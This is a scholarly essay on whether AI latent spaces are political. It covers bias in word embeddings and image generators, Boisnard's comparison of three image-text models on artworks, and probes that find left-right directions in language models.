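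Defenders of fidelity can call the occupational result a success. A historian who studies the division of labour needs embeddings that reflect it, and embeddings that placed every job equally close to "he" and "she" would hide the inequality. On this view, any fault lies in how people use the embeddings. Caliskan and her co-authors similarly call such associations stereotyped but reserve "prejudiced" for actions based on them.

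Their example is machine translation. Turkish uses the same pronoun, "o", for "he" and "she", and Google Translate at the time used "he" in a sentence about a doctor and "she" in one about a nurse. Suppose that 60 per cent of doctors are men. A program that always writes "he" for a doctor is wrong 40 per cent of the time. One that randomly writes "he" 60 per cent of the time and "she" 40 per cent of the time is wrong 48 per cent of the time. A developer who wants the fewest errors will therefore always use "he", and a 60 per cent majority of men among doctors becomes 100 per cent in the translations.

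This supports the view that the fault lies in the use, because the record was accurate and the decision rule exaggerated it. A different program could show both translations. But record and use are sometimes harder to separate. The program that ranks job applicants by their closeness to "nurse" turns distances directly into decisions. Developers who release a model for such rankings can foresee this, so it is not enough for them to say that the distances are accurate. Translations also end up on the web, so a biased use can become part of the record that later models learn from.

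The argument that accuracy is a virtue is a much better defence of the occupational associations than of the racial associations with names. The share of women among nurses can be checked against a census, but no census can establish that some people's names are more pleasant than others. The embeddings are accurate about how people write, which may itself reflect prejudice, but that doesn't make them accurate about the people who have those names. Anyone making this argument has to say what the embeddings are accurate about, and agreement between models doesn't show that.

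The third premise is therefore false as stated, because much of what an accurate model would record has political causes. This doesn't mean the record itself is political. A photograph of a segregated school, for example, shows the result of a policy, but the photograph may or may not be political.

The Platonic hypothesis also does not predict that bias will disappear. Huh and colleagues expect larger models to exaggerate bias less, so that their biases "more accurately reflect the data's biases". If they are right, the most capable models would all reproduce the associations that Caliskan and her co-authors found. Li and colleagues warn that such convergence could spread the same errors across many applications. A user who suspected one model of a slant could no longer check it by consulting another. Models would also vary less, and Fisher and colleagues hoped that variety would make AI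 systems as a whole more neutral.

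## What "political" can mean when said of a representation

A photograph of a segregated school shows the result of a policy, and some people would call it political for that reason alone. Others might call it political because it takes a side, because of what the photographer left out of the frame, because campaigners used it to change the law, or because people fought over whether a newspaper should print it. The same five senses of the word occur in arguments about latent spaces:

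- subject matter: the representation is about politics;
- partisan lean: it favours one party or ideology;
- visibility: it makes some people or things noticeable and others not;
- power: using it shifts power or benefits from some people to others;
- contested origin: it results from a decision that people dispute.

### A vote map, a thermometer and an image generator

Political scientists map the US Congress from its voting records. In the best-known method, NOMINATE, developed by Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal, a computer gives each member a position and each vote two positions, one for "yes" and one for "no". It adjusts all the positions until most of the recorded votes are for the outcome nearer the member. A member at 0.3 will probably vote yes if "yes" is at 0.5 and "no" is at −0.1. Nobody specifies the positions, as in a latent space.

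OpenAI released the image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022. It is long out of date, but critics developed much of their case using it. *A sign that spells* (Offert and Phan, 2024) cites a study in which it produced images of people who looked white and male 97 per cent of the time for prompts such as "CEO" or "director".

| Sense | Vote map | Thermometer | Image generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject matter | Yes | No | Not usually |
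| Partisan lean | No, if one rule applies to all members | No | White faces alone don't show one |
| Visibility | Bills that never reach a vote leave no trace | Shows heat but not humidity | Shows white people unless the prompt asks for others |
| Power | If donors use it to choose whom to fund | If a rule lets workers stop above some temperature | If its pictures affect how people see a profession |
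| Contested origin | Leaders' choice of which bills to put to a vote | Choice of Fahrenheit or Celsius | Choice of training pictures and of how to correct the default |

The vote map is plainly about politics, yet it can be accurate and favour nobody.

The thermometer shows how easily a representation can count as political in some of the other senses. Americans have argued over whether to give up Fahrenheit, so the scale has a contested origin. But 86 °F and 30 °C are the same temperature, and both scales rank hot and cold days the same way. A dispute about how a representation came about may not change what it represents. The thermometer affects power only through the rule that somebody attaches to it.

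The image generator is the hard case because it has no obvious political subject and no known party affiliation. Yet many people feel there is something political about a generator that produces an image of a white man almost every time it is given the word "director".

### The default white face

Ordinary image compression exploits repetition. It can store the red in a photograph of a tomato in little space because red occurs so often. CLIP, which DALL·E 2 used to connect prompts with pictures, instead gives the photograph a vector that has meaning only through its closeness to other vectors, such as those of other tomatoes. Offert and Phan call this semantic compression. They argue that it turns human concepts, including race, into positions in a space, from which the generator rebuilds them in a form that seems to have no history or politics. They call the rebuilt versions machinic concepts.

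Offert and Phan argue that whiteness survives this process. By whiteness they mean not only skin colour but also the usually unmentioned standard from which other people count as different. A user who types "a lawyer" gets a white lawyer and has to add a word to get any other kind. In their view the model reproduces Western visual culture all too accurately, and they deny that the problem is simply a gap in the data that more pictures would fill.

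Their main evidence is OpenAI's attempt to change the default. In July 2022 the company announced a technique that it said made users 12 times more likely to report that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds, but it did not explain how the technique worked. The same day, a Twitter user, Andy Baio, published the results of prompts that ended with "a sign that spells". DALL·E 2 drew people holding signs with words such as "woman", "black" and "Asian". Baio concluded that OpenAI was adding these words to some prompts without telling users, and that the generator had drawn them as the text of the sign. Offert and Phan comment that OpenAI had fixed the user and left the model as it was. With the next version, DALL·E 3, OpenAI rewrote prompts openly. ChatGPT turned a request for a lawyer into one for a "young East Asian male lawyer" and showed the user the new prompt.

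The signs are good evidence about the correction but weaker evidence about the latent space. If OpenAI did not change the weights, the default was still in them. But editing prompts is quick and cheap, so the choice doesn't show that retraining would have failed. Adding one word was enough to produce an Asian lawyer, so DALL·E 2 could represent such lawyers. The problem was which lawyer it drew when the prompt didn't specify race. Offert and Phan did not examine the vectors, so the default may have come from CLIP, from the part of DALL·E 2 that turns vectors into pictures, or from both.

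The picture-making part can certainly contribute. Image generators commonly use a technique called guidance, which exaggerates whatever distinguishes pictures that fit the prompt from pictures in general. At a guidance strength of 3, the odds of a property become roughly

(odds among pictures that fit the prompt)³ / (odds among all pictures)²

Suppose that 70 per cent of the lawyers in the training pictures are white, against 60 per cent of all the people in them. The odds of being white are then 7 to 3 for lawyers and 3 to 2 for everyone. Guidance here cubes the first odds and divides by the square of the second, which gives about 5.6 to 1, so the generator would draw a white lawyer about 85 per cent of the time. This supports Offert and Phan's view that critics should study models as well as datasets. It also counts against their claim that the trouble is the model's accuracy, since here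 the model exaggerates the pattern in its data.

Adding words to prompts can go badly wrong, as when Google's Gemini produced pictures of racially diverse Nazis in early 2024. Many people called this an overcorrection, but Offert and Phan call it an undercorrection because the pictures erase the injustice that made a correction necessary. Jacobsen (2025), in *Machine Learning, Synthetic Data, and the Politics of Difference*, makes a related complaint about artificial training data. Datagen, a company that closed in 2024, let customers design synthetic people by choosing eyebrows, glasses and an ethnicity from a list that included "african", "east_african" and "north_european". Jacobsen objects that this treats race as a setting that customers can change independently of the others, as if it had nothing to do with power in society.

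DALL·E 2's default is therefore political in the visibility sense, and the dispute over the correction also makes its origin contested. Offert and Phan do not measure whether the pictures caused anyone to lose a job or change their opinion, so it remains open whether the default is political in the power sense.

### Governing through a model

In *A world model*, Amoore, Campolo and colleagues (2024) are mainly concerned with power. They call a technology's logic political if it contributes to activity "aiming to shape, guide or affect the conduct of some person or persons". On their account, the political logic of generative AI has four parts: generativity, latency, sequences, and the combination of pre-training with fine-tuning.

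Generativity means that a model estimates the distribution its training data came from and draws new examples from that estimate. In a demonstration by the software company Palantir, a military operator asks a language model for three courses of action against enemy equipment, and the model proposes an air attack, long-range artillery and a tactical team. Amoore and colleagues argue that drawing options from an estimated distribution closes off alternatives, and they ask what distribution would have yielded de-escalation. The example is weaker than it looks, because the operator had asked for ways "to target this enemy equipment", which by itself made de-escalation an unlikely answer.

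Latency is the promise that compression will reveal hidden tendencies. Given the text "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 continued with "Polish", although nothing in the prompt identified the pattern as nationality. Legal challenges have made governments remove nationality from the inputs of some algorithms, but a model that can infer nationality doesn't need it as an input. In 2023 Britain's Home Office invited developers to a three-day event on using AI to reduce the backlog of asylum applications, which might draw on thousands of hours of past interviews. Amoore and colleagues fear that a model would use such interviews to extract the factors that decide future claims. They acknowledge that they cannot observe the latent space of an asylum system directly.

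Amoore and colleagues' argument about sequences concerns attention, the mechanism that transformers use to relate distant parts of their input. They see something similar in government, where officials hope to connect distant records and events without first stating a rule for why they belong together. Their examples include policing and cancer treatment.

Finally, developers pre-train one model on a huge amount of general text, then fine-tune it for a particular task or describe the task in a prompt. Doing a task from a description alone, with no examples, is called zero-shot learning, and Amoore and colleagues call the corresponding style of government "zero shot politics". A department that once needed data about its own field can now put its questions to a general model. The UK Cabinet Office, for instance, planned to test a language model that drafts answers to parliamentary questions.

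These examples show that governing with generative AI is political, but they do less to show that any particular latent space is. Attention works the same way in a model used to study genomes, and Amoore and colleagues say that they assume no causal relation between the technical concepts and the political ones, only "resonances". A sceptic could accept all four parts and reply that the politics begins when a ministry buys the model. Amoore and colleagues would answer that it begins earlier, because an official who consults a model about closing a hospital is already choosing among options that the model has shaped. To assess that answer for a given model, one would have to compare the options it offers with those that officials would otherwise have considered.

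### Archives, class stories and who can be heard

Antonio Somaini, a historian and theorist of visual media, treats latent spaces as a new way of processing the past in his essay *Latent Spaces: AI, Art, and the Archive* (2026). In *What Is an Image?*, an interview in Kunstkritikk, he describes them as "a system of inclusion and exclusion". Training compresses cultural material into vectors, and whatever was marginal in the material tends to be lost. Archives have always excluded things, but Somaini thinks the cause has changed from the intentions of people and institutions to mathematical operations. An autoencoder that loses a rare property while preserving a common one is a small example. But people still choose the training data and the objective, so he overstates the change.

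Somaini draws on Michel Foucault's idea of the archive. CinEXmedia's *Antonio Somaini Questions the Future of Archive in the Age of AI* reports that Foucault used the word to mean "the general system of the formation and transformation of statements" rather than a collection of documents. This system is the set of conditions that makes a statement possible at one time and not at another. For example, French doctors in the early nineteenth century began to testify that some killers suffered from "homicidal monomania", a madness whose only symptom was the crime. A century earlier someone could have said those words, but no court would have recognised them as an expert's finding.

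A trained network is more like this archive than like a building full of papers, because its weights make some outputs likely and others unlikely. But unlikely outputs are still possible. A user could get DALL·E 2 to draw an Asian lawyer by asking for one, whereas the eighteenth-century doctor could not have made his diagnosis count by rephrasing it. *The Latent Space Trial* (Negueruela del Castillo, Foye and colleagues, 2026) is a performance in which scholars prosecute and defend latent space in a mock court. It calls the archive view "largely metaphorical" but still draws from it the serious charge that compression erases what is particular and marginal.

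Somaini's political example is a museum exhibition for the 250th anniversary of US independence. In one of its AI-generated videos, John Adams says "Facts do not care about your feelings", a phrase associated with the conservative commentator Ben Shapiro. The video is political on almost any definition. But someone probably wrote the line for Adams, in which case the example concerns how people use a generator rather than how its vectors are arranged.

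In *The Political Unconscious* (1981), the literary critic Fredric Jameson describes the ideologeme as the smallest meaningful unit of the hostile ways in which social classes talk about one another. It can be an opinion or a miniature story. One of his examples is *ressentiment*, the nineteenth-century story that the poor revolt because they envy their betters, and that failed intellectuals stir them up. This story presents a complaint about wages as a fault of character. Jameson finds it in the novels of George Gissing.

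A latent space could contain traces of an ideologeme. If a model placed pictures of strikers closer to "envious" than to "underpaid", even when the pictures gave no hint of envy, it would have picked up from its captions part of the story that strikers act out of envy. Jameson's term requires a conflict between groups, so the closeness of "lawyer" to "courtroom" does not qualify, and not every stereotype does.

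The most influential idea for the visibility sense is the French philosopher Jacques Rancière's "distribution of the sensible", which Boisnard also takes up. In *The Politics of Aesthetics*, Rancière uses "sensible" to mean what the senses can perceive, and the distribution is the system of seemingly self-evident facts that settles what a community shares and who has a part in it. Plato held that artisans could not take charge of common affairs because their work left them no time for anything else. Aristotle held that a slave understands language but does not possess it. In both cases, a division between people comes before any law or vote and determines whose utterances count as speech rather than noise. In *Interview with Jacques Rancière* (2011), he traces the idea to his efforts to find out what workers themselves thought and wanted, and how they came to find their condition intolerable.

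Applying Rancière to latent spaces requires care with his vocabulary, because he calls the established division of roles "the police" and keeps the word "politics" for acts that disrupt it. One of his examples is Jeanne Deroin, who made the exclusion of women visible by standing for the French legislature in 1849, when women could neither vote nor be elected. In these terms, a generator that draws white lawyers by default belongs to the police, and an act that challenged the default would be politics. Baio's unfinished sentence may come closer to such an act than OpenAI's added words.

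### If every classifier is political

Like unequal weighting, the visibility sense applies to nearly everything. A machine that sorts tomatoes by redness ignores taste, and a spam filter shows some messages and hides others. If that makes them political, then every classifier is political and the word no longer distinguishes anything.

Some critics come close to accepting this. Offert and Phan follow Amoore (2021), who reasons in *The deep border* that such a space "can settle on what is important", and conclude that feature space is a political space. But Amoore's description also fits the tomato sorter. Offert and Phan's own tomato example raises the same difficulty. CLIP compresses pictures of tomatoes and pictures of people by the same process, so semantic compression cannot be the whole reason why the result is political for people and not for tomatoes.

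The other broad senses have the same defect, because almost any useful device benefits someone and somebody can dispute almost any decision. A defender could reply that everything is political, but to different degrees. The question would then be how political a given latent space is, and the broad definition provides no way to measure that.

A better reply is to narrow the visibility sense to orderings that affect people's standing. A person's standing is what they count as in a community and what they can therefore claim from others, such as a vote, a hearing, a job, medical care or being believed. This narrowing fits Rancière's own examples, which are about artisans and slaves and concern who may govern and whose words count.

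The narrower sense separates the cases well. It excludes the tomato sorter, a network that gives edges more weight than colours when it compares chairs, and normally a thermometer. But if a forehead thermometer reads too low on dark skin and a hospital admits patients by their readings, the error affects who can claim a bed and is political even though nobody intended it. The narrower sense also excludes a vote map that sits unread in a library, because the map is about politics but doesn't affect anyone's standing.

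The things being ordered need not be people. Suppose a network that analyses satellite images places herders' grazing land close to "unused" and far from "farm". The network compares only patches of ground, but if a government uses that comparison to grant land rights, the herders may lose a claim that farmers keep.

An eye test for drivers is a borderline case. It affects what people may do, yet few would call it political if it is accurate and the rule is sensible. One could accept such cases as slightly political, or add the requirement that people have reasonable grounds to dispute the ordering. The second option brings in part of the contested-origin sense and explains why the same test would become political if the authorities set the standard so high that it kept most old people off the road.

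Applying the word "affect" also requires evidence. DALL·E 2's default is the right kind of ordering because it concerns people and who looks like a director. To show that it affected anyone's standing, we would need to know where the pictures went and what they changed, for instance whether schoolchildren who saw them became less likely to think of a Black woman as a possible director. The African masks are one step further away because they are objects. Their place in SigLIP's ranking could affect people if a museum used the model to decide which works visitors find under "art" and which under "politics", and therefore whose ancestors count as artists.

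## A comparison of three image-text models

Schneider notes in *On the Explainability of Vision–Language Models in Art History* (2026) that art-historical platforms already use CLIP "out of the box" to search and analyse collections, although it is often unclear which concepts its embeddings encode. Boisnard's *Ethology of Latent Spaces* (February 2026) examines how much the results depend on the choice of model. Ethology is the study of animal behaviour, and Boisnard similarly infers each model's tendencies from its outputs for the same works.

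### What the study found

The 301 artworks date from the fifteenth to the twentieth century. They include works by Rembrandt and Vermeer, photographs by Larry Clark, and non-Western works such as the African masks. Boisnard compared a large version of OpenAI's CLIP, an OpenCLIP model trained on the public LAION collection, and SigLIP, trained on Google's WebLI. He placed every work on axes between two opposed texts, starting with simple visual properties, then objects, then ideas.

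On the axis from "building-landscape" to "human body-face", SigLIP gave its highest body scores to figures with classical proportions. It gave lower scores to the distorted bodies of Egon Schiele and Francis Bacon, whereas Bacon's paintings took four of the top ten places in OpenCLIP. SigLIP also placed Vermeer's *The Wine Glass*, which shows people indoors, on the landscape side. Boisnard suspects that WebLI's captions describe modern paintings with words such as "expressionism" rather than "human body".

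The models diverged further on ideas. The table gives the share of works that fell on one side of three axes.

| Side of the axis | OpenAI CLIP | OpenCLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politically engaged, not apolitical | 33.3% | 4% | 59.4% |
| Colonial and exotic, not aesthetic and formal | 69.6% | 81.8% | 9.2% |
| Subversive and critical, not institutional and canonical | 74.9% | 72.3% | 85.8% |

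In OpenAI CLIP, the works with the highest political scores were by Ernst Ludwig Kirchner, Joseph Kosuth, Larry Clark and Otto Dix. All fifteen masks fell on the apolitical side, although some paintings by Gauguin and some cubist Picassos influenced by African masks fell on the engaged side. In OpenCLIP, works by Schiele and Clark scored highest. In SigLIP, four of the top ten works were masks, including the top two, which scored 0.052 and 0.050.

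All three models placed most of the works (between 70 and 77 per cent) on the order side of an axis running from order and harmony to power and domination. They differed on Vermeer's *The Music Lesson*, which SigLIP placed on the domination side (0.026), while OpenAI CLIP (−0.066) and OpenCLIP (−0.083) placed it on the order side. Boisnard suggests that SigLIP has absorbed critical readings of the bourgeois home as a place where men held power over women.

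### Boisnard's terms

Boisnard calls a model's pattern of differential salience its algorithmic sensitivity. This pattern comes from the training data and objective, and it can arise without anyone intending it.

Computational latent politicization is the process by which political categories form in a latent space without anyone encoding them. Boisnard attributes it to unevenness in what people write about different things. Following Rancière and Jameson, he uses "political" to mean a way of dividing what is visible, which comes before any explicit ideology.

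Boisnard's third term, emergent bias, refers to bias that forms in the many relations between vectors during training and that researchers can detect only by comparing models. He distinguishes it from two familiar kinds. Statistical bias is a measurable departure from a reference distribution, as when a collection underrepresents a group. Normative bias is a departure from an ethical or political standard, such as discrimination in hiring. He argues that neither fits the masks, because there is no reference distribution for the true political engagement of an artwork and no agreed standard for judging it.

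He also assigns each model a "scopic regime", a term the historian Martin Jay used for the ways of seeing characteristic of modern Europe. He calls OpenCLIP's regime entropic because its politics are accidental and inherited from the web. OpenAI CLIP's regime is institutional and reproduces the hierarchies of Western museums. SigLIP's regime is semiotic and projects the vocabulary of contemporary criticism onto pictures.

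### Where zero lies

The table gives the share of works that score above zero, so its figures depend on what zero means. In an ideal network, a work scoring zero would go with the two phrases in the same proportion as the training images do overall. OpenCLIP was trained on images from LAION and SigLIP on images from WebLI, so zero would represent a different balance between the phrases in each model, even if both were ideal.

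Real networks add a further problem, the gap between image vectors and text vectors. Researchers have tried to close it by shifting both. Let g be the average image vector minus the average text vector. The correction subtracts αg from every image and adds αg to every text, where α sets its strength. Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026), in *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, show that this raises the scores of some texts more than others. For an axis with left pole L and right pole R, their formula implies

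new score = old score − α (g · R − g · L)

if one leaves out the final step of rescaling the vectors to length 1. The correction term does not depend on the image, so every artwork moves by the same amount. If g · R is −0.53, g · L is −0.50 and α is 0.5, every score rises by 0.015. The order of the works stays the same, but more of them count as politically engaged.

A shift of this size would matter a lot for the masks, whose scores in OpenAI CLIP range from −0.028 to −0.001 and average −0.015.

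| Amount added to every score | Masks on the engaged side |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 of 15 |
| 0.005 | 2 of 15 |
| 0.010 | 4 of 15 |
| 0.015 | 6 of 15 |
| 0.020 | 10 of 15 |
| 0.030 | 15 of 15 |

Performance does not show that the original zero is the right one either. Sato and colleagues tested CLIP on ten image collections and found that a moderate correction often made it better at naming what a picture showed, but a strong one made it worse.

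A small score can reflect a noticeable difference because the models multiply cosine similarities by a large scale factor. However, nobody knows what baseline to measure the scores from.

One remedy is to correct for a text's average similarity to all the images under study, as does the tool described in *Interactive Discovery and Exploration of Visual Bias in Generative Text-to-Image Models* (2025). Boisnard makes no such correction. If he had set zero at the score of the middle work in each model's ranking, about half the works would have counted as engaged in every model, and the contrast between 4 and 59.4 per cent would have disappeared.

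Another remedy is to compare two groups of works, as Ghate and colleagues do in their tests of pleasantness:

effect size = (average score of group 1 − average score of group 2) / standard deviation of all scores

The standard deviation measures how widely the scores spread. Suppose a group of European portraits averaged −0.005 in OpenAI CLIP, against −0.015 for the masks, and the standard deviation was 0.010. The effect size would be −1. Adding 0.015 to every score would raise the averages to 0.010 and 0, but the effect size would still be −1. Doubling every score would not change it either.

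Boisnard also uses the spread of the scores to characterise the three regimes. The standard deviation, averaged over his axes, was 0.044 in OpenCLIP, 0.024 in OpenAI CLIP and 0.014 in SigLIP. He concludes that OpenCLIP is the most unstable model and SigLIP the most coherent. But spread depends on the scale of the scores, and SigLIP's scale may simply be smaller. Its highest score on the brightness axis was 0.052, compared with 0.129 in OpenAI CLIP and 0.143 in OpenCLIP. Dividing all of OpenCLIP's scores by three would reduce its average spread to about SigLIP's without changing its ranking of the works.

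### Disagreement about brightness

Boisnard's method treats disagreement between models as the sign of an emergent bias. But the models also disagreed on the axis from "deep shadow" to "bright luminosity", which has no obvious political meaning.

Four of the ten works that OpenAI CLIP ranked brightest were neon pieces by Kosuth. OpenCLIP's list had four paintings by Paul Signac and two by Van Gogh. SigLIP ranked one of Rembrandt's anatomy lessons, a scene of dark clothes and shadow, third. No image file appeared in all three lists.

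Brightness can at least be checked by averaging the pixel values of each photograph. Some of the disagreement may come from the word "bright", which can describe a picture that shows a lamp, has vivid colours or is mostly pale. Training may also contribute. Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Low-Level and Texture Human-CLIP Alignment*, found that CLIP's agreement with people's low-level judgements of image quality peaked early in training and then declined. They did not test brightness, but their result is a reason not to expect a finished model to measure it accurately.

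Models also disagree when an axis measures nothing. The six networks that Bux and colleagues studied hardly agreed on which grey shapes were "loud" and which were "quiet". To show that the disagreement over politics means more than this, one would have to calculate how well the models' rankings agree on the political axis, and compare that with their agreement on brightness and on a deliberately meaningless pair of words. If they agreed no better on politics than on the meaningless pair, the most likely conclusion would be that the political phrases don't correspond to anything stable in at least one of the models.

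### The wording of the poles

People don't normally caption pictures with the phrases on the main axis, "apolitical neutral" and "political engaged". They commonly call beige furniture "neutral" and couples who plan to marry "engaged". As with the "unreal" in "Unreal Engine", a model could therefore place pictures near either word for reasons unrelated to politics.

Even words with no content can affect the scores. CLIP's users often put the name of a category into a template such as "a photo of a ...". *Decoupling Template Bias in CLIP* (2025) reports that pictures closer to the empty template in the latent space were also closer to the completed phrase, whatever the category.

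No direct replication of Boisnard's study appears to have been published, but a later study used a similar method. In *Disentangling Algorithmic Bias from Archival Artifacts*, Singh, Bhatia and Joshi (2026) tested whether two models rated art by men more highly than art by women. They scored 743 works from the Metropolitan Museum of Art with OpenAI CLIP and with an OpenCLIP model of the same architecture trained on LAION, using three pairs of phrases to measure value. Each score is the difference between the probabilities of the two phrases in a pair, with probability divided among ten phrases in all. The table gives the average score across all the works.

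| High-value phrase | Low-value phrase | OpenAI CLIP | OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| "an important masterpiece of fine art" | "a minor, forgettable work of art" | −0.004 | +0.116 |
| "a museum-quality masterwork" | "an amateur painting" | +0.026 | −0.053 |
| "a groundbreaking and influential artwork" | "a decorative craft object" | −0.035 | +0.002 |

All three pairs are supposed to measure much the same thing, but the sign changes from pair to pair within each model, and the two models have opposite signs on every pair. Someone who used only the "masterpiece" pair would have concluded that OpenCLIP gave the collection the higher rating, and would have concluded the reverse from the "museum-quality" pair alone.

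Singh and colleagues found no significant difference between works by men and by women in either model. The artist's gender, the medium, the century and the picture's proportions together explained less than 2 per cent of the variation in scores. The researchers concluded that such scores lie close to a "noise floor" and are too coarse to prove a model fair.

A given model always gives the same picture the same score, so the variation is not quite "noise". It may depend on something that Singh and colleagues did not record, such as the subject of the picture. Their sample was also about three-quarters paintings and included nothing from the museum's department of African art. The study is therefore a reason not to read much into the sign of a score on a single pair of phrases, but it doesn't show that the masks' high rank in SigLIP is an accident.

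### Data, loss or chance

Boisnard attributes the differences between the models to their data, architecture and training objectives. The two CLIP models share an architecture and a type of loss, so the gap between them probably comes from the data and from details of training, such as the batch size and the random starting weights. On the main political axis, this gap is 29 percentage points, slightly more than the 26 points between OpenAI CLIP and SigLIP, though both figures depend on where zero lies.

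SigLIP differs from the CLIP models in both training data and loss, so we cannot tell how much each contributed to its results. Boisnard suggests that the loss matters because comparing whole batches gives CLIP a more global and complex perception than SigLIP gets from separate pairs. But both losses give the same axis scores in the ideal case, so the loss could explain the masks' position only through the ways real training falls short of that ideal.

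Separating the causes would require training four models, one for each combination of two losses and two data collections. If the masks ranked at the top whenever a model was trained on WebLI, the data would be responsible. Training each model twice from different random starting weights would show how much of the difference was due to chance.

Boisnard suggests that captions of African art in the training data probably mention colonialism, resistance and cultural identity, while captions of Western art keep to style and technique. This is plausible, and such a difference is how mutual information would raise the masks' scores. He connects it with what critics call algorithmic coloniality, in which software reproduces colonial habits of thought, such as treating Western art as universal and other art as ethnic or political.

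His explanation of the colonial axis seems to conflict with his hypothesis about captions. Only 9.2 per cent of the works fell on SigLIP's colonial side, and he suggests this may be because WebLI contains little postcolonial criticism. Yet captions that linked masks with colonialism should have moved the masks towards that side as well. Both explanations can be true if the masks are among the 28 or so works on the colonial side. If they are not, the hypothesis about captions is doubtful.

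Outsiders can count the captions in LAION but not those in WebLI, which Google has not released. This makes OpenCLIP a better model for testing this kind of explanation, even though its results for the masks are less striking.

### Whether emergent bias can be irreducible to data

Boisnard says that emergent bias cannot be reduced to the statistical properties of the training data. He also says that captions, which are part of the training data, probably caused the masks' scores. Whether these claims conflict depends on what "irreducible" means.

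It might mean that no simple count reveals the bias. Suppose none of 1,000 captions of masks contains the word "political", but 300 contain "resistance", which often appears beside "political" in the captions of other pictures. A count of masks described as political would give zero, yet a network could still learn to place masks near "political". The cause would be hard to find but entirely in the data.

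It might instead mean that the data produce the bias only when the network is trained in a certain way. Captions would then be part of the cause, and the same captions could have a different effect in another network. This reading is consistent with everything Boisnard says about captions. But if he meant that the bias arises independently of the data, his own explanation of the masks would be wrong.

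Caption counts did not explain all the gender associations that Girrbach and colleagues found in CLIP. They suggest that the rest may come from indirect associations or from the model amplifying a bias. They add that the optimisation method and the way training samples the data may also affect how strongly a model inherits a bias, but testing this would require training CLIP from scratch.

Comparing finished models cannot show whether a bias is emergent, meaning that it goes beyond the training data. If WebLI contains more captions that link masks with politics, SigLIP will differ from CLIP because of an ordinary statistical bias, and Boisnard's comparison would give the same result as it would for an emergent bias. Evidence of an emergent bias has to come from models trained on the same data.

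Boisnard also holds that emergent bias cannot be corrected without transforming the architecture. This doesn't follow if captions contribute to the bias, because developers could change the captions. Geirhos and colleagues, for example, changed which cues their network relied on by repainting its training pictures, without changing its architecture.

*The Algorithmic Unconscious* (Boisnard, 2026), his companion paper on language models, contains a clearer example of a bias built into a mechanism. It compares how tokenizers split parallel sentences in English and Arabic. The Arabic versions, which included North African dialects, took between 1.6 and nearly 4 times as many tokens, depending on the tokenizer. Companies usually charge by the token and a model can process only a limited number at once, so Arabic speakers pay more and can fit in less text. This disadvantage arises before the language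 model processes any text, but data still play a part, because the tokenizers' vocabularies consist mainly of pieces of English.

### The limits Boisnard states

Boisnard acknowledges that 301 works are enough to show tendencies but too few to support statistical generalisations. He chose them by his own criteria, which may have favoured the result he expected. He did not measure how far his five additional axes overlap. He accepts that his method reveals differences between models but does not establish their causes.

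Another limitation is that he drew his maps of the latent spaces with t-SNE, a technique that places long vectors on a flat page and keeps close neighbours together but distorts larger distances. On these maps he observed a "curvature" from Picasso's paintings towards the African masks but none in the other direction, and took this as a sign that the space is biased in favour of Picasso.

Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it cannot be one-sided in this way, but nearest-neighbour relations can. If a Picasso lies at 0 on a line and two masks lie at 2 and 3, the Picasso's nearest neighbour is the mask at 2, but each mask's nearest neighbour is the other mask. This happens whenever the masks resemble one another more than they resemble the Picasso, and it requires no preference for Picasso. Boisnard himself says that the curvatures are only heuristic indications and that measuring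 cosine distances directly would be more reliable.

The most important limitation is the wording of the axes. Boisnard writes that his choice of terms reflects his own critical assumptions and that other terms would probably give different results. He adds that such differences would further confirm his thesis that geometric closeness does not reliably match similarity in meaning.

If "political engaged" and "activist" put different works at the top, that would support the general thesis, because closeness to either phrase would be an unreliable guide to how political a work is. But it would undermine his more specific claims, which need results that hold when the wording changes. If SigLIP ranked the masks first with one pair of phrases and last with another that meant much the same, there would be no good reason to say that SigLIP associates African art with political engagement, or that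 its regime is semiotic and OpenAI CLIP's institutional.

A thesis that any result would confirm cannot be tested. Boisnard could make his thesis testable by saying in advance which results would count against it. For instance, he could write ten pairs of phrases for political engagement before looking at any scores, and predict that the masks will rank higher in SigLIP than in OpenAI CLIP on at least eight pairs.

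### The order of the works

With the original phrases, the models rank the same works differently. In OpenAI CLIP, a third of the works scored above zero and every mask scored below it, so about a hundred works ranked above the highest-scoring mask. In SigLIP, no work ranked above the highest-scoring mask. Adding a constant to all of a model's scores, or multiplying them by a positive number, would not change these rankings.

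Anyone using the models to search a collection would see the difference. A search for the ten works with the highest political scores would return works by Kirchner, Kosuth, Clark, Dix and Luigi Russolo with OpenAI CLIP. With SigLIP, it would return four masks, four Picassos, Ludwig Meidner's *Apocalypse* and a different painting by Russolo.

The Picassos also suggest another explanation for the masks' position. At least one of the Picassos is cubist, and Picasso based the angular, simplified faces in some of his paintings on African masks. SigLIP's scores may therefore reflect a visual style linked to revolt in captions of avant-garde art, and the masks may rank highly because they look like Picassos. Scoring carved European carnival masks on the same axis would help test this explanation. If they ranked as high as the African masks, the carved faces would be a more likely cause than the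 content of captions about Africa.

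## Political directions inside language models

The masks' scores can't be checked against a correct answer because nobody records how politically engaged each artwork is. Politicians are easier to study because they belong to parties and vote in public. Researchers can test whether a language model's activations contain information about a politician's political position, then change the activations and see whether the model's answers change.

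Such tests can show that a model represents politics, but this doesn't mean the model leans left or right. Even a neutral election analyst has to tell a left-wing speech from a right-wing one. A model leans if its answers tend toward one side when the user hasn't asked for one.

### Lawmakers and their voting records

In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) looked for a left–right direction in three small chat models, Llama-2, Mistral and Vicuna. Their data covered the US president and members of the 2019–2021 Congress, 552 politicians in all. They asked each model for a statement by each politician and supplied the start of the answer, "In 2019, [name] said that". They then recorded the activations before the model wrote anything.

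The activations came from attention heads, the parts of a transformer layer that bring in information from other words in the text. Llama-2 has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, and each of these 1,024 heads got its own probe. The probe multiplied each of the head's numbers by a weight and added the results to predict a politician's DW-NOMINATE score. DW-NOMINATE is a version of the vote map described earlier, and its main dimension runs from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). Kim and colleagues trained the probes on half of the politicians, tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves.

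Predictions from the best head in each model had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the real scores. Averaging the predictions of the 32 best heads raised this to between 0.86 and 0.89. Replacing the linear probes with small neural networks hardly improved the predictions, so a single direction in a head captures most of what those networks can extract from it.

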